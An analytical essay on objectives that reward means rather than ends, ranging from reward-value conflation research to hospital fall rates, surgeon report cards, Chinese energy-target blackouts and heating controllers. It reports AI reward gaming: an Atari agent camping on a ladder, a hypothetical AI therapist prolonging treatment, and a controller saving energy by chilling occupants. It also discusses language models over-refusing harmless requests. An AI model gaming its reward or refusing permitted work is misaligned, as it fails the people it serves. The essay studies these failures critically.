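People usually want to prevent incidents as a means to something else. For example, they want a station without accidents so that they can catch trains. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies what happens when an objective rewards such a means as if it were the end.

They distinguish the reward of a state, which is what people get from being in it, from its value, which also reflects what it is likely to lead to. A proxy conflates the two when, apart from a change of scale or a constant, it equals

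(1 − β) × reward + β × value

where β, the degree of conflation, is above 0 and at most 1. At β = 1 the proxy consists entirely of value.

The main example has three states, which a concert hall can illustrate. On most days the hall waits for a booking, which is worth 0. Before each concert it must close for a day of safety checks, which is worth -1. The concert is worth a large amount, say 100, and the hall then goes back to waiting. If the chance of a booking is 1 in 100 each day, a full cycle takes 102 days on average and is worth 99 in total, or about 0.97 a day.

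Now suppose the designers also want to encourage safety, so the proxy gives 5 points for each day of checks. Running concerts then earns 105 points per cycle, or about 1.03 a day, while closing the hall for checks and never reopening it earns 5 a day. A system that maximizes the proxy therefore keeps the hall closed, which is the worst available result for people, at −1 a day. Any bonus above about 1 point, a hundredth of a concert's value, has this effect.

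Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, leads to this worst case in their three-state example if the final reward is large enough and the wait is long enough. This is possible because the system can't often revisit the state people really want, but can easily stay in the preparatory state, which is worth much less than average. The theorem covers only this example, and they leave a general version to future work.

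A target of "no incidents" goes further than a small bonus because it leaves concerts out of the objective entirely. Adding them back may not be enough, since the hall's proxy gave full credit for every concert and still scored a closed building higher than an open one.

Conflation can also arise when nobody chooses a bonus. A common method of training AI systems infers a reward function from people's choices between short sequences of behavior. People choose with the future in mind, as when someone who dislikes vegetables eats them to stay healthy. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose this way between single steps, but the method assumes they care only about immediate reward, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, given enough data. With longer sequences, the method learns a mixture of reward and value.

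Marklund and colleagues point to a 2018 experiment in which Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must use a ladder to get a key, which is needed to complete the level. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there because being on the ladder earned a high learned reward. It could collect that reward indefinitely, whereas completing the level would have ended the game. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that gets credit whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. Curing the patient would end the credit, so the therapist scores best by repeating one-minute exercises indefinitely.

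### Agents that end the episode early

The agent on the ladder kept going because each step brought a reward. Reinforcement learning agents usually train in episodes, each a single run of a task. If each step brings a penalty instead, an agent has an incentive to end the episode early, because that stops the penalties.

Suppose a walking robot loses 1 point per second and needs 60 seconds to reach a door. Walking there scores −60. If falling over ends the episode after 2 seconds, falling scores −2, so the robot does best by falling. A bonus of 100 for reaching the door raises the score for a successful walk to 40. But a robot that is still learning, and that wanders for the full 60 seconds every time and reaches the door once in 20 attempts, averages −55, which is still worse than falling. It may learn to fall before it learns to walk, and then it gets no more practice at walking.

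Kostrikov and colleagues described this bias in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2019), a paper on agents that learn by imitating demonstrations. Some common reward formulas could produce only negative numbers, which encouraged agents to end episodes early, while others could produce only positive numbers, which encouraged agents to keep going when they should have finished. The paper proposes learning a reward for the state after the episode ends, so that stopping no longer counts as zero by default. Similarly, an objective that counts only harms gives an empty world a score of zero only because it assigns no value to the absence of people.

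A robot that falls over in a simulator reduces only its own activity, not people's. It would also reduce people's activity if it ended its episode by pressing an emergency stop that halted their work.

### Language models that refuse

When a language model refuses a harmless request, the person doesn't get the help they asked for. But if training rewards only harmlessness, refusing every request is an optimal policy, because a refusal contains no dangerous instructions.

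Bai and colleagues at Anthropic ran into a mild form of this in 2022, when they trained an assistant on human ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. They reported that many versions overreacted to anything remotely sensitive, such as by recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Later that year, in *Constitutional AI*, they explained that crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. They noted that an assistant that answered every question with "I don't know" would be harmless but completely useless.

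Researchers then began to measure over-refusal, the refusal of safe requests. Röttger and colleagues built a test, *XSTest*, from 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a running computer program. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38 percent of them. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 refused 0.07 percent of harmless requests in its own test and Claude Sonnet 4 refused 0.23 percent. The gap between the Llama and Claude rates doesn't measure progress because the tests are too different. Röttger and colleagues chose prompts likely to trigger refusals.

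In *OR-Bench* (2025), Cui and colleagues compared many models and found that those that refused toxic prompts more often were also more likely to refuse safe prompts that looked suspicious. The rank correlation between the two was about 0.9.

Developers have since changed what they reward. In August 2025, OpenAI described safe completions, a method it used to train GPT-5. The method multiplies a score for safety by a score for helpfulness, so a safe answer that gives no help scores zero, as does a helpful answer that is completely unsafe. A refusal can still score above zero if it explains itself and offers a safe alternative. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models treats the risks of excessive caution as just as real as the risks of causing harm.

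A refusal rate also depends on which questions people keep asking. Suppose nurses ask an assistant 1,000 questions a month about dangerous doses, and it refuses 100. If the nurses stop asking those 100, the assistant answers the same 900 the next month, and its refusal rate falls from 10 percent to zero.

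## Safety records that improve because people withdraw

Like the assistant's refusal rate, a hospital's fall rate can drop because people withdraw. The patients who might have fallen no longer get up. Whether anyone notices depends partly on the denominator the hospital uses to calculate the rate.

### One record, three measures

Exposure can be measured in trips, miles walked or hours on foot, among other units. A district might compare the number of injuries to children walking on their own in two years a decade apart.

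| | Earlier year | Later year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 10,000 | 8,000 | −20% |
| Walks per child | 200 | 100 | −50% |
| Injuries | 40 | 20 | −50% |
| Injuries per 1,000 children | 4 | 2.5 | −37.5% |
| Injuries per million walks | 20 | 25 | +25% |

The total halved and the rate per child fell by more than a third, yet each walk became a quarter more dangerous. As in the town of 100,000 residents, an official judged on the total gets credit if families move away or children stay in. Using the rate per child usually removes the credit for families moving away, but not for children staying in. Only the rate per walk would show the official that the streets had become more dangerous.

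The rate per walk has weaknesses too. It improves if the riskiest walks stop, as when the town's frail residents stayed at home. It also improves if children take many extra walks in very safe places, such as around a playground, while the dangerous road remains as dangerous as before.

It also matters whether risk is measured per trip or per mile. If a one-mile walk to school results in 1 injury per million trips, and a five-mile drive to a different school results in 2, driving is twice as risky per trip but less than half as risky per mile. A per-mile target would therefore favor the drive, even though the child is more likely to get hurt on the way to school.

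Officials in the three cases that follow wanted safer roads, safer wards and better surgery. None of them chose withdrawal as a goal.

### English children and the journey to school

The share of English 7- and 8-year-olds who got to school without an adult fell from 80 percent in 1971 to 9 percent in 1990. In *Children's Freedom and Safety* (2023, first published in 1992), Hillman and Adams attribute the change mainly to parents' fear of traffic. They contrast it with Britain's road safety record, which showed that annual child road deaths had halved since 1923 even though traffic had increased more than 25-fold.

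Child road deaths per unit of traffic had fallen by about 98 percent. But traffic volume is a poor measure of children's exposure, which also depends on how much time they spend near traffic. Fewer children can die on a road that carries 25 times as many cars if their parents no longer let them cross it.

The survey figures are more reliable than adults' memories of their own childhoods. In 1990 the researchers resurveyed the schools from their 1971 study with almost identical questionnaires. The share of children travelling alone had fallen by a factor of nearly nine. If the number of children and journeys had stayed the same, the risk of each unaccompanied journey could have quadrupled and injuries on such journeys would still have fallen by more than half. The fall in injuries therefore can't rule out a rise in risk, though it doesn't show that one occurred.

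Mayer Hillman led the original research. In his foreword to a later international comparison, *Children's Independent Mobility* (Shaw, Bicket and colleagues, 2015), he writes that the reduction in road injuries seems to have come largely from making children travel with an adult until a later age. The surveys don't test this directly, because they recorded what children did and what their parents allowed, not the number of injuries per walk.

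DiGuiseppi, Roberts and Li came closer to testing this in *Influence of changing travel patterns on child death rates from injury* (1997). They combined death records for England and Wales with data on how far children travelled, and compared 1985 with 1992.

| Child road deaths, 1985 to 1992 | Change per child | Change per mile travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | −37% | −24% |
| Cyclists | −38% | −20% |
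| Car occupants | −21% | −42% |

Walking became less deadly per mile, so the drop in walking explains only part of the fall in child pedestrian deaths. If children had walked as far in 1992 as in 1985, at the 1992 risk per mile, pedestrian deaths per child would have fallen by 24 percent instead of 37. By this estimate, about a third of the improvement came from less walking, and nearly half of the improvement for cyclists came from less cycling. Children travelled many more miles by car in 1992, so deaths per child among car occupants would have been lower if their mileage had stayed the same.

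Several things could explain the fall in deaths per mile. Better emergency care saves children who would once have died, and slower traffic or better brakes make collisions less severe. Adults walking with children may also have helped. The study can't separate this closer supervision from safer streets, because it counts a mile walked with a parent the same as a mile walked alone. It also covers only the last years of the period between the two surveys.

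Children's independence kept falling after 1990. In 2013 the Policy Studies Institute, the London research group behind these surveys, reported that 86 percent of English primary school children were allowed to travel home from school alone in 1971, 35 percent in 1990 and 25 percent in 2010. In Germany the figure was 76 percent in 2010.

For the international comparison, Shaw and colleagues worked with partners to survey 18,303 children aged 7 to 15 in 16 countries between 2010 and 2012. Finland came first by a wide margin. Most Finnish 7-year-olds could go to places within walking distance alone, and most 8-year-olds could cross main roads alone. England ranked well behind the leading group of Finland, Germany, Norway, Sweden, Japan and Denmark, but ahead of countries such as France, Australia and Italy. Sampling and survey methods differed between countries, so small gaps in the ranking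 mean little. The Finnish result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that cars and prosperity must keep young children from going out alone.

Traffic seemed to be the strongest influence on what parents allowed. Their decisions made sense for each family, since a parent can keep a child off a dangerous road but can't redesign it. Shaw and colleagues warn that keeping children away may only postpone the risk, because they then meet heavy traffic at a later age without having practiced on quieter streets. Their first recommendation is to make roads less dangerous instead of keeping children off them.

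The case is fairly weak evidence about incentives. Nobody paid parents for a lower injury count, and the surveys don't show that road safety targets caused parents to keep their children in. It is better evidence about outcomes, because children lost a great deal of independence and part of that loss appeared in official statistics as improved safety.

### Hospital falls after Medicare stopped paying

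American hospitals had a direct incentive to prevent injuries from falls. In October 2008, Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, stopped paying hospitals extra to treat injuries from falls during a stay. It had listed these injuries among "never events", complications it considered reasonably preventable.

The penalty was modest. According to KFF Health News' *Fear Of Falling*, Medicare still pays for the patient's care but no longer moves the hospital to a higher payment tier because of the fall. Congress later added a 1 percent cut in federal payments for the quarter of hospitals with the worst rates of falls and other hospital-acquired conditions, which is more serious for a hospital already losing money.

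The usual measure of patient falls doesn't account for how much patients move. National Quality Forum's *Patient Fall Rate* (2011) defines it as total falls per 1,000 patient days, where a patient day is one patient on the ward for one day. Two wards might each have 1,000 patient days, with all falls happening while patients are walking. On the first, each patient walks for an hour a day and there are 4 falls. On the second, each patient walks for 15 minutes a day and there are 2 falls. The second ward has half as many falls per 1,000 patient days but twice as many per hour of walking.

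In *Impact of the CMS no-pay policy on hospital-acquired fall prevention related practice*, Fehlberg, Lucero and colleagues (2017) examined electronic records from four hospitals between 2005 and 2010 for the use of bed alarms, sitters who stay with a patient, room changes and physical restraints. After the no-pay policy began, nurses were more likely to use at least one of these (adjusted odds ratio 1.67). The clearest increase was in bed alarms, which alert staff when a patient starts to get up (adjusted odds ratio 2.34, 95 percent confidence interval 1.41 to 3.90). If 10 patients in 100 had alarms before the change, that ratio implies about 21 in 100 had them afterwards. Alarms might have been spreading anyway, though, and four hospitals can't represent the whole country.

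In *Impact of Fall Prevention on Nurses and Care of Fall Risk Patients*, King, Pecanac and colleagues (2018) interviewed 27 nurses and nursing assistants about their hospitals' "zero falls" goals. The interviews suggest that intense messages from administrators made staff afraid of falls, and that some responded by restricting the movement of patients at risk. The study is too small to show how common this was, but nurses had a motive to do it, because they may be blamed for a fall and probably won't be blamed for keeping a patient in bed all day.

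The effect on falls themselves is less clear. Waters, Daniels and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of Medicare's Nonpayment for Hospital-Acquired Conditions*, studied 1,381 hospitals through 2010 and found no significant change in the trend for injurious falls. Trends did improve for two common infections covered by the same policy, those from central lines and urinary catheters. Hospitals already had well-tested ways to prevent these infections, but Medicare acknowledged in its rule that it had not identified specific guidelines for preventing falls.

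That contrast may explain why falls were a risky target. A hospital that knows how to insert a line cleanly can prevent infections without treating fewer patients. But a hospital that doesn't know how to make walking safer has few options other than discouraging it.

A longer study, *Impact of the Hospital-Acquired Conditions Initiative on Falls and Physical Restraints* (Shorr, Staggs and colleagues, 2019), followed 2,862 nursing units in 734 hospitals from 2006 to 2015 and found some improvement. Falls dropped from 3.9 to 3.0 per 1,000 patient days and injurious falls from 1.0 to 0.6. Both were already declining before the payment rule. Falls declined by about 1.5 percent a year before the rule and about 3.6 percent a year after it. Injurious falls also declined faster, but the change became statistically significant only over seven years. Because the study had no control group, Shorr and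 colleagues couldn't confidently attribute the faster declines to the rule.

The results on physical restraints are evidence against the simplest account of withdrawal. Critics had feared that hospitals would restrain more patients, but the share of patients in restraints fell from 1.6 to 0.6 percent. The decline started well before 2008 and slowed in later years. Restraint use was also one of Medicare's quality indicators, so a hospital that used more restraints to prevent falls would have improved one official figure and worsened another.

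Medicare tracked the use of restraints but not bed alarms. In the four hospitals that Fehlberg and colleagues studied, orders for restraints fell while bed alarms increased. Staff may have replaced the tracked restriction with the untracked one. But an alarm doesn't hold anyone down, and its official purpose is to bring a nurse who can help the patient walk.

The most direct evidence of withdrawal would be a drop in walking after 2008. Hospitals must report falls, but KFF Health News notes that they don't typically track how often patients get up. The best-known figure comes from *The underrecognized epidemic of low mobility during hospitalization of older adults* (2009), a study that used motion sensors on 45 male patients aged 65 and over at a veterans' hospital. On average, the men lay in bed for 83 percent of the measured time. The median patient stood or walked for 43 minutes a day,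 although 35 of the 45 were willing and able to walk a short distance by themselves.

The researchers collected the data behind that number in 2006 and 2007, before the payment rule took effect, though critics of the rule often cite it. *Twenty-four-hour mobility during acute hospitalization in older medical patients* (2013) found much the same thing in Denmark, which doesn't have Medicare. Patients who could walk independently lay down for a median of 17 hours a day and spent 1.1 hours standing or walking. So the rule can't be the main reason older patients stay in bed. Pain, weakness, drips, catheters and staff shortages all contribute.

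Nancy Foster of the American Hospital Association told KFF Health News that the policy could unintentionally limit patients' mobility, but that the association was hearing otherwise from the wards: "They're getting people up and moving." The geriatrician Kenneth Covinsky disagreed, saying the policy had created a climate of fear in which staff tell patients not to move. His research found that a third of patients aged 70 and over leave the hospital more disabled than when they arrived. Illness causes some of that disability, and the figure alone doesn't show how much bed rest causes.

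Bed rest plausibly harms patients, though, and may also worsen the hospital's fall record. According to Nicoli, Costa e Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Mobility in Hospitalised Older Adults*, long immobility contributes to physical and mental decline and makes later falls and fractures more likely. Some of those falls will happen at home, where they don't count against the hospital.

Bed alarms are harder to defend because it is unclear whether they prevent falls. A trial protocol, *Disinvestment in the presence of uncertainty*, cites a 2018 review that pooled two trials and estimated the relative risk of falling with alarms at 0.93. The confidence interval ran from 0.38 to 2.24, so alarms might have prevented most falls or more than doubled them.

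The trial that followed, unusually, removed alarms from wards that already used them. Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, recruited 18 wards in Melbourne. All began with their usual alarm use, then switched in pairs, at randomly assigned times, to using alarms for fewer than 3 percent of patients or for none. Hospital representatives had decided in advance that alarms would have to prevent at least 2 falls per 1,000 bed days to justify their cost and disruption. The wards averaged about 10 falls per 1,000 bed days at the start.

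| Change in alarm use | Estimated extra falls per 1,000 bed days | Upper confidence limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced | 0.22 | 2.00 |
| Eliminated | 0.90 | 3.68 |

Reducing alarms narrowly passed the test, with an upper limit just under the threshold of 2. Eliminating them didn't pass, because the data couldn't exclude a larger increase in falls. Neither change produced a statistically significant difference. Patients on wards that eliminated alarms reported that alarms disturbed their sleep less often.

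Wards assigned to eliminate alarms were alarm-free in only 29 of 45 monthly observations, which would tend to hide any effect. The trial also didn't measure how much patients walked, so it can't show whether the alarms had been keeping them in bed.

Together, the American studies give reasonable evidence that the rule changed what nurses did and weaker evidence that it reduced injuries. How much the rule reduced walking is unknown because almost nobody measured it.

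### Report cards for heart surgeons

The children and the hospital patients reduced their own activity, or someone else restricted it. In surgery, the doctor withdraws by declining to operate. In 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, and individual surgeons' results soon followed. Pennsylvania published its first report in 1992.

A death rate per operation leaves out people who never have surgery. Suppose 100 patients could benefit from a bypass. Eighty have a 2 percent chance of dying after surgery. The other 20 are sicker, with a 10 percent chance of dying after surgery and a 25 percent chance without it.

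| Policy | Deaths after surgery | Deaths without surgery | Deaths per 100 operations | Deaths per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operate on everyone | 3.6 | 0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Operate on the healthier 80 | 1.6 | 5 | 2.0 | 6.6 |

Turning away the sicker patients nearly halves the published rate and nearly doubles the number of deaths.

Both states knew about this problem and adjusted for risk by comparing each surgeon's deaths with the number a statistical model predicted. This helps only to the extent that the model accounts for the risks the surgeon can see. Suppose the model gives the 20 sickest of 100 patients an 8 percent risk of death, but the surgeon can see that their risk is really 10 percent. Operating on all 100 would lead to an average of 3.6 deaths against a predicted 3.2. Operating on only the healthier 80 would match the prediction, so the surgeon would still look better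 by refusing the other 20.

Hannan and colleagues reported in *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* (1994) that the risk-adjusted death rate fell by 41 percent between 1989 and 1992, from 4.17 to 2.45 percent. The unadjusted rate fell less, from 3.52 to 2.78 percent, because hospitals were recording sicker patients.

Green and Wintfeld, in *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons* (1995), pointed out that the recorded share of patients with chronic lung disease had more than doubled in about two years. They suspected that hospitals had become keener to record risk factors, since each one raised the predicted number of deaths. The increase may not mean, then, that hospitals were treating more high-risk patients.

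In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and Satterthwaite used Medicare records from 1987 to 1994 to judge how ill patients were without relying on the hospitals' own coding. Their measure was hospital use in the year before treatment, which a surgeon couldn't change after the fact. They compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with trends in states that had no report cards. They also followed elderly heart attack patients whether or not they had surgery, so that surgeons' choice of patients couldn't affect who was in the sample.

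Bypass patients in the two states became healthier relative to bypass patients elsewhere. The number of operations rose, but the extra operations went to healthier patients. The report cards also improved the matching of patients to hospitals. On balance, Dranove and colleagues found higher spending and worse health outcomes, particularly among sicker patients, and concluded that the report cards had reduced welfare at least in the short run.

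Surveys of doctors show a similar pattern. In *Influence of Cardiac-Surgery Performance Reports on Referral Practices and Access to Care* (1996), Schneider and Epstein asked Pennsylvania's heart specialists about the reports. Sixty-three percent of the surgeons said they were less willing to operate on the most severely ill patients, and 59 percent of the cardiologists reported more difficulty finding a surgeon for them. But doctors who disliked publication had a reason to exaggerate, and surgeons who said they were reluctant may still have operated.

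Peterson and colleagues, also using Medicare data, judged New York's program much more favorably in *The Effects of New York's Bypass Surgery Provider Profiling on Access to Care and Patient Outcomes in the Elderly* (1998). Between 1987 and 1992, deaths within 30 days of a bypass fell by 33 percent among the state's elderly patients, compared with 19 percent nationwide. Heart attack patients became more likely to get a bypass, and the share of New Yorkers who left the state for the operation fell slightly. Peterson and colleagues saw no sign that the program had limited access.

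The studies disagree partly because they compare different groups of patients. Peterson and colleagues studied only New York and stopped at 1992, while Dranove and colleagues added Pennsylvania and two more years. Both studies are compatible with a growing number of operations, because surgeons can operate on more people overall while becoming choosier about the sickest. Deaths among bypass patients would fall if surgery improved or if surgeons selected healthier patients.

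The later study measures how risky an operation will be by the patient's hospital use in the previous year, which is only a rough guide. Its comparison is valid only if the two states would otherwise have followed the same trend as the rest of the country. Its data also end too early to show whether surgeons adapted, or whether better risk adjustment reduced the avoidance. It is also uncertain whether publication caused the earlier fall in deaths after surgery. *Statewide Quality Improvement Initiatives and Mortality After Cardiac Surgery* (1997), by Ghali and colleagues, reports a similar decline in Massachusetts, which had no public report cards.

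The incentive to avoid sicker patients is therefore better established than the net effect on health. Some of the withdrawal may even have helped patients. *The Predictive Accuracy of the New York State Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery Report-Card System* (Jha and Epstein, 2006) found that surgeons whose patients had the highest death rates were much more likely than others to retire or leave practice after each report. Patients who then went to a better surgeon still got the operation.

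## Emissions, energy and cost targets

Carbon dioxide emissions, like injuries, add up to a total that falls when there are fewer people or when people do less. Energy analysts often break a country's total into four factors with the Kaya identity, named after the Japanese energy economist Yoichi Kaya:

emissions = population × output per person × energy per unit of output × emissions per unit of energy

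This works like the earlier equation for injuries, except that it splits the burden per unit of activity in two: how much energy the activity takes, and how much carbon dioxide that energy releases. Take a country of 10 million people that emits 120 million tonnes a year. It can halve its emissions in four ways:

| Change | People | Output per person | Energy per dollar of output | CO2 per megajoule | Emissions (tonnes) |
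|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 million | $40,000 | 5 MJ | 60 g | 120 million |
| Fewer people | 5 million | $40,000 | 5 MJ | 60 g | 60 million |
| Less output | 10 million | $20,000 | 5 MJ | 60 g | 60 million |
| Higher efficiency | 10 million | $40,000 | 2.5 MJ | 60 g | 60 million |
| Cleaner energy | 10 million | $40,000 | 5 MJ | 30 g | 60 million |

Population measures human presence, and output per person roughly measures human activity. Output per person is only a rough measure because playing football in the park adds nothing to output, while a new machine can raise output without anyone doing more.

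Engineers can rarely eliminate the risk of injury from a trip, but they could in principle produce energy without releasing carbon dioxide. If a country used only clean energy, its population and output would no longer affect its total emissions, and an emissions objective would stop favoring an emptier country. Until then, both still matter, and officials can often change output very quickly.

### Blackouts to meet a target

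Between 2006 and 2010, China aimed to cut its energy intensity, the energy used per unit of economic output, by 20 percent. Jin (2013) describes the Target Responsibility System, through which the central government passes national targets down to local governments and enterprises as mandatory requirements.

Anping, a county in Hebei province known for making wire, had to cut its energy use by 6.6 percent in 2010 but managed 0.9 percent in the first six months. Watts's *Chinese County Resorts to Blackouts in Pursuit of Energy Efficiency* reports that the county then cut electricity to homes, factories and public buildings for 22 hours every three days. SHINE's *Big power cuts ordered* adds that the order covered schools, hospitals and streets, and that residents complained they couldn't work, cook or take a bath. Another Hebei county, Zaoqiang, left people with four hours of electricity a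 day.

Elsewhere, officials mostly restricted industry. The city of Tangshan set production limits for 30 iron and steel plants and, China Daily (2010) reported, threatened to cut off power and water to any that exceeded them. AP's *China Blackouts Factories, Villages To Meet Energy Targets* describes idle steel mills and phone factories, and a city that turned off its street lights.

Dialogue Earth's *Too much, too late* suggests that local governments were reluctant to shut companies that contributed heavily to local output, which may explain why a county would black out homes instead of closing its dirtiest factories. A target for energy intensity, the energy used per unit of output, strengthens that reluctance because household activities such as cooking use energy but add almost nothing to measured output. Suppose a county uses 100 units of energy to produce 100 units of output. Its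 factories use 80 units of energy and produce all the output, while homes and public buildings use the other 20. Cutting power to homes and public buildings by a third lowers intensity by about 6.7 percent. Closing a tenth of the factories, if they are no dirtier than the rest, leaves 92 units of energy and 90 of output, so intensity rises by about 2 percent.

News reports describe Anping's target as a cut in energy use, which a blackout of either kind would help to meet. The target was almost certainly the cause, because local officials gave it as their reason. But they were acting against the wishes of the ministry responsible for industry. Its spokesman, Zhu Hongren, told reporters that cutting power to homes and businesses to meet energy targets was "never allowed", according to SHINE's *Ministry forbids power cut as bureaucrats try to meet energy target*. The ministry was responding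 to press coverage of the blackouts, which would have counted as progress in the energy figures.

### Targets and shortages in 2021

A much larger wave of power cuts followed in 2021. At least 20 of China's 31 provinces restricted electricity use in September and October, according to BOFIT's *Weekly Review 40/2021* (2021), a publication of the Bank of Finland. Provinces by then had two energy targets, one for total consumption and one for intensity. But many of the cuts had nothing to do with either target. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 30 September 2021* (2021) summarizes how Chinese news outlets explained them:

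| Provinces | Main reported cause |
|---|---|
| Jiangsu, Yunnan, Zhejiang | Local governments ordered factories to cut back to meet energy targets |
| Guangdong, Hunan, Anhui | Power shortages forced factories to run at off-peak hours |
| The three north-eastern provinces | Coal was scarce and expensive, and wind power fell sharply |

The worst reported harm to people was in the north-east, where homes lost power without warning. A blackout stopped the ventilation in one foundry there, and 23 people went to the hospital with carbon monoxide poisoning, according to Caixin's *Power Outages Are Putting Lives at Risk in China’s Energy-Rich Northeast* (2021). These injuries should not be attributed to the energy targets, because a shortage of coal and wind would have caused blackouts anyway.

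The causes of rationing overlapped in some provinces. Carbon Brief's *How power shortages might accelerate China’s climate action* cites Chinese analyses that also attributed the north-eastern outages partly to a rush to hit targets, although one expert called the lack of coal the fundamental cause. Officials in every province had a career incentive to hurry, because in mid-September the national planning agency said it would give energy targets more weight when assessing them. Oxford Institute for Energy Studies' *Will China’s power crunch shift its climate policy* (2022) concludes that the targets added pressure but were not the main cause of rationing in every province.

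The 2010 blackouts are the better evidence because the clearest target-driven power cuts in 2021 fell on factories. Workers lost work and income but still had electricity at home.

### One fewer child

*The climate mitigation gap* (Wynes and Nicholas, 2017) compared personal choices that reduce emissions in developed countries, using 148 scenarios from 39 sources. Having one fewer child, which reduces human presence, saved by far the most, an average of 58.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. Living without a car saved 2.4 tonnes and eating a plant-based diet saved 0.8.

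The saving of 58.6 tonnes a year is several times what one person in most developed countries emits because it includes the emissions of later generations. The method, which Murtaugh and Schlax published in 2009, assigns a parent half of each child's emissions, a quarter of each grandchild's, and so on.

Suppose everyone emits 10 tonnes a year for 80 years, or 800 tonnes in total, and every couple has two children. A parent is assigned half of one child's emissions, or 400 tonnes. That child would have two children, who together emit 1,600 tonnes, and the original parent is assigned a quarter of this, which adds another 400. Each later generation also adds 400. After ten generations the total is 4,000 tonnes, or 50 tonnes a year over the original parent's 80 years.

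Van Basshuysen and Brandstedt objected in a comment on the paper that this counts the same emissions several times. A grandchild's flight appears in the accounts of the grandchild, the parents and the grandparents, so everyone's accounts add up to far more than the world emits. They proposed a different way to assign responsibility. Their objection is strong if the question is who is responsible for which emissions, but weaker if it is what would happen without the child, because the descendants' emissions would be missing too.

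Their other objection, which applies to both questions, is that Wynes and Nicholas left out futures in which global emissions fall to zero or below. In the example above, the saving falls from 50 tonnes a year to 5 if only the child's generation emits anything. If the child's own emissions decline steadily from 10 tonnes to zero over 30 years, the saving is about 0.9 tonnes a year, less than the figure for living without a car. (The saving from giving up a car would also shrink as cars became cleaner.) So most of the original estimate depends on people continuing to emit for centuries at roughly today's rate.

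Wynes and Nicholas were giving advice that readers could ignore. A couple deciding whether to have a child can weigh the emissions against everything else they care about. A system that ranked actions only by tonnes of emissions saved would put having one fewer child first and would have no reason to consider anything else. Russell's climate system arrived at its campaign against parenthood in roughly this way.

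### Heating controllers that leave people cold

Building managers face the same conflict on a smaller scale, because much of a building's energy goes to keeping people comfortable. Researchers have trained many controllers to save energy, usually with a reward that subtracts both energy use and a weighted measure of discomfort:

reward = −energy − w × discomfort

Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, tested twelve values of the weight w on discomfort, from 0.02 to 2, in a detailed simulation of a house in Brussels with a heat pump. They measured discomfort in kelvin-hours; one kelvin-hour is one degree outside the comfort range for one hour. At the lowest weights, the best-scoring plan was to leave the heating off, which produced 2,390 kelvin-hours of discomfort over two weeks, an average of about 7 degrees outside the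 range.

| Controller | Energy (kWh per m²) | Discomfort (kelvin-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Heating off, the optimum at very low weights | 0 | 2,390 |
| Conventional controller | 2.50 | 59 |
| Learned controller, w = 2 | 2.11 | 13 |
| Learned controller, comfort as a constraint | 2.81 | 7 |
| Planning controller, comfort as a constraint | 2.30 | 4 |

With a weight of 2, the learned controller used less energy than the conventional one and kept the house more comfortable. Much of the gain came from forecasts, which let it start heating before the occupants' comfort range tightened. The same design can leave people freezing or improve on an ordinary thermostat, depending on the weight. The weight is hard to interpret by itself, because its effect also depends on the building and on how the designers measure energy and discomfort.

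The comfort constraint, meant to remove the need for a weight, worked like a very large weight because no controller could satisfy it all the time. The house had no cooling and sometimes started outside the comfort range. Constraints are better suited to requirements that a building can always meet. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes a design that handles indoor air quality outside the learned controller, which guarantees ventilation whatever the controller learns.

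A field test gives better evidence of harm than a simulation because real occupants can complain. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) compares two controllers that each ran for a month in an occupied house in Indiana. One planned ahead with a fixed model of the house, and the other kept learning while it ran. The occupants' preferred temperature averaged 19.5 °C over the day.

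| | Constant setting | Planning controller | Learning controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy saved, adjusted for weather | – | 18.1% | 20.9% |
| Energy saved, also adjusted for indoor temperature | – | 11.3% | 8.0% |
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
| Predicted share of people dissatisfied | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |

By these estimates, well over half of the learning controller's savings came from keeping the house colder. The controller also raised predicted dissatisfaction above the 10 percent that practitioners usually accept, and the occupants reported discomfort three times. Two of those times, the house was at 18 °C, the temperature they had requested for that hour.

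The numbers are uncertain because the test covered one house, the controllers ran in different winters, and the 20.9 percent figure has a confidence interval of 2.6 to 38.3 percent. Still, this is a documented case of a learned controller saving energy partly by leaving the occupants worse off.

The learning controller probably underheated the house because it chose temperatures using a second set of weights, which had not fully adjusted to the price its reward put on discomfort. That price was $3 per degree-hour, while electricity cost 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Keeping the house one degree warmer for a day took about 5 kilowatt-hours, or 75 cents, and a day spent one degree too cold cost $72 in the reward, so the controller should have chosen to heat. But it had learned the starting values of the second set of weights from old data, and the $3 price only guided gradual updates to them.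 They were still changing when the month ended. Designers can therefore set a high price on discomfort and still deploy a controller that acts on a much lower one.

Giving comfort a low weight doesn't always cause discomfort. *Quantifying the Energy Floor* (Li and Zhang, 2026) used a simulator of a California office building that gave comfort a weight of 0.2 and energy and carbon a combined weight of 0.8. The best plan kept the heating at its minimum, which caused no discomfort on a mild July day. The same weights could produce very different results in January.

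That office reward also sets discomfort to zero whenever the building is unoccupied, regardless of temperature. This is sensible because an empty room doesn't need to be warm, but it also means the controller stops losing points for a cold office once everyone has left. In the simulator, people come and go regardless of the temperature, so the controller can't learn to drive them out. In a real office it could, especially if it also booked meeting rooms.

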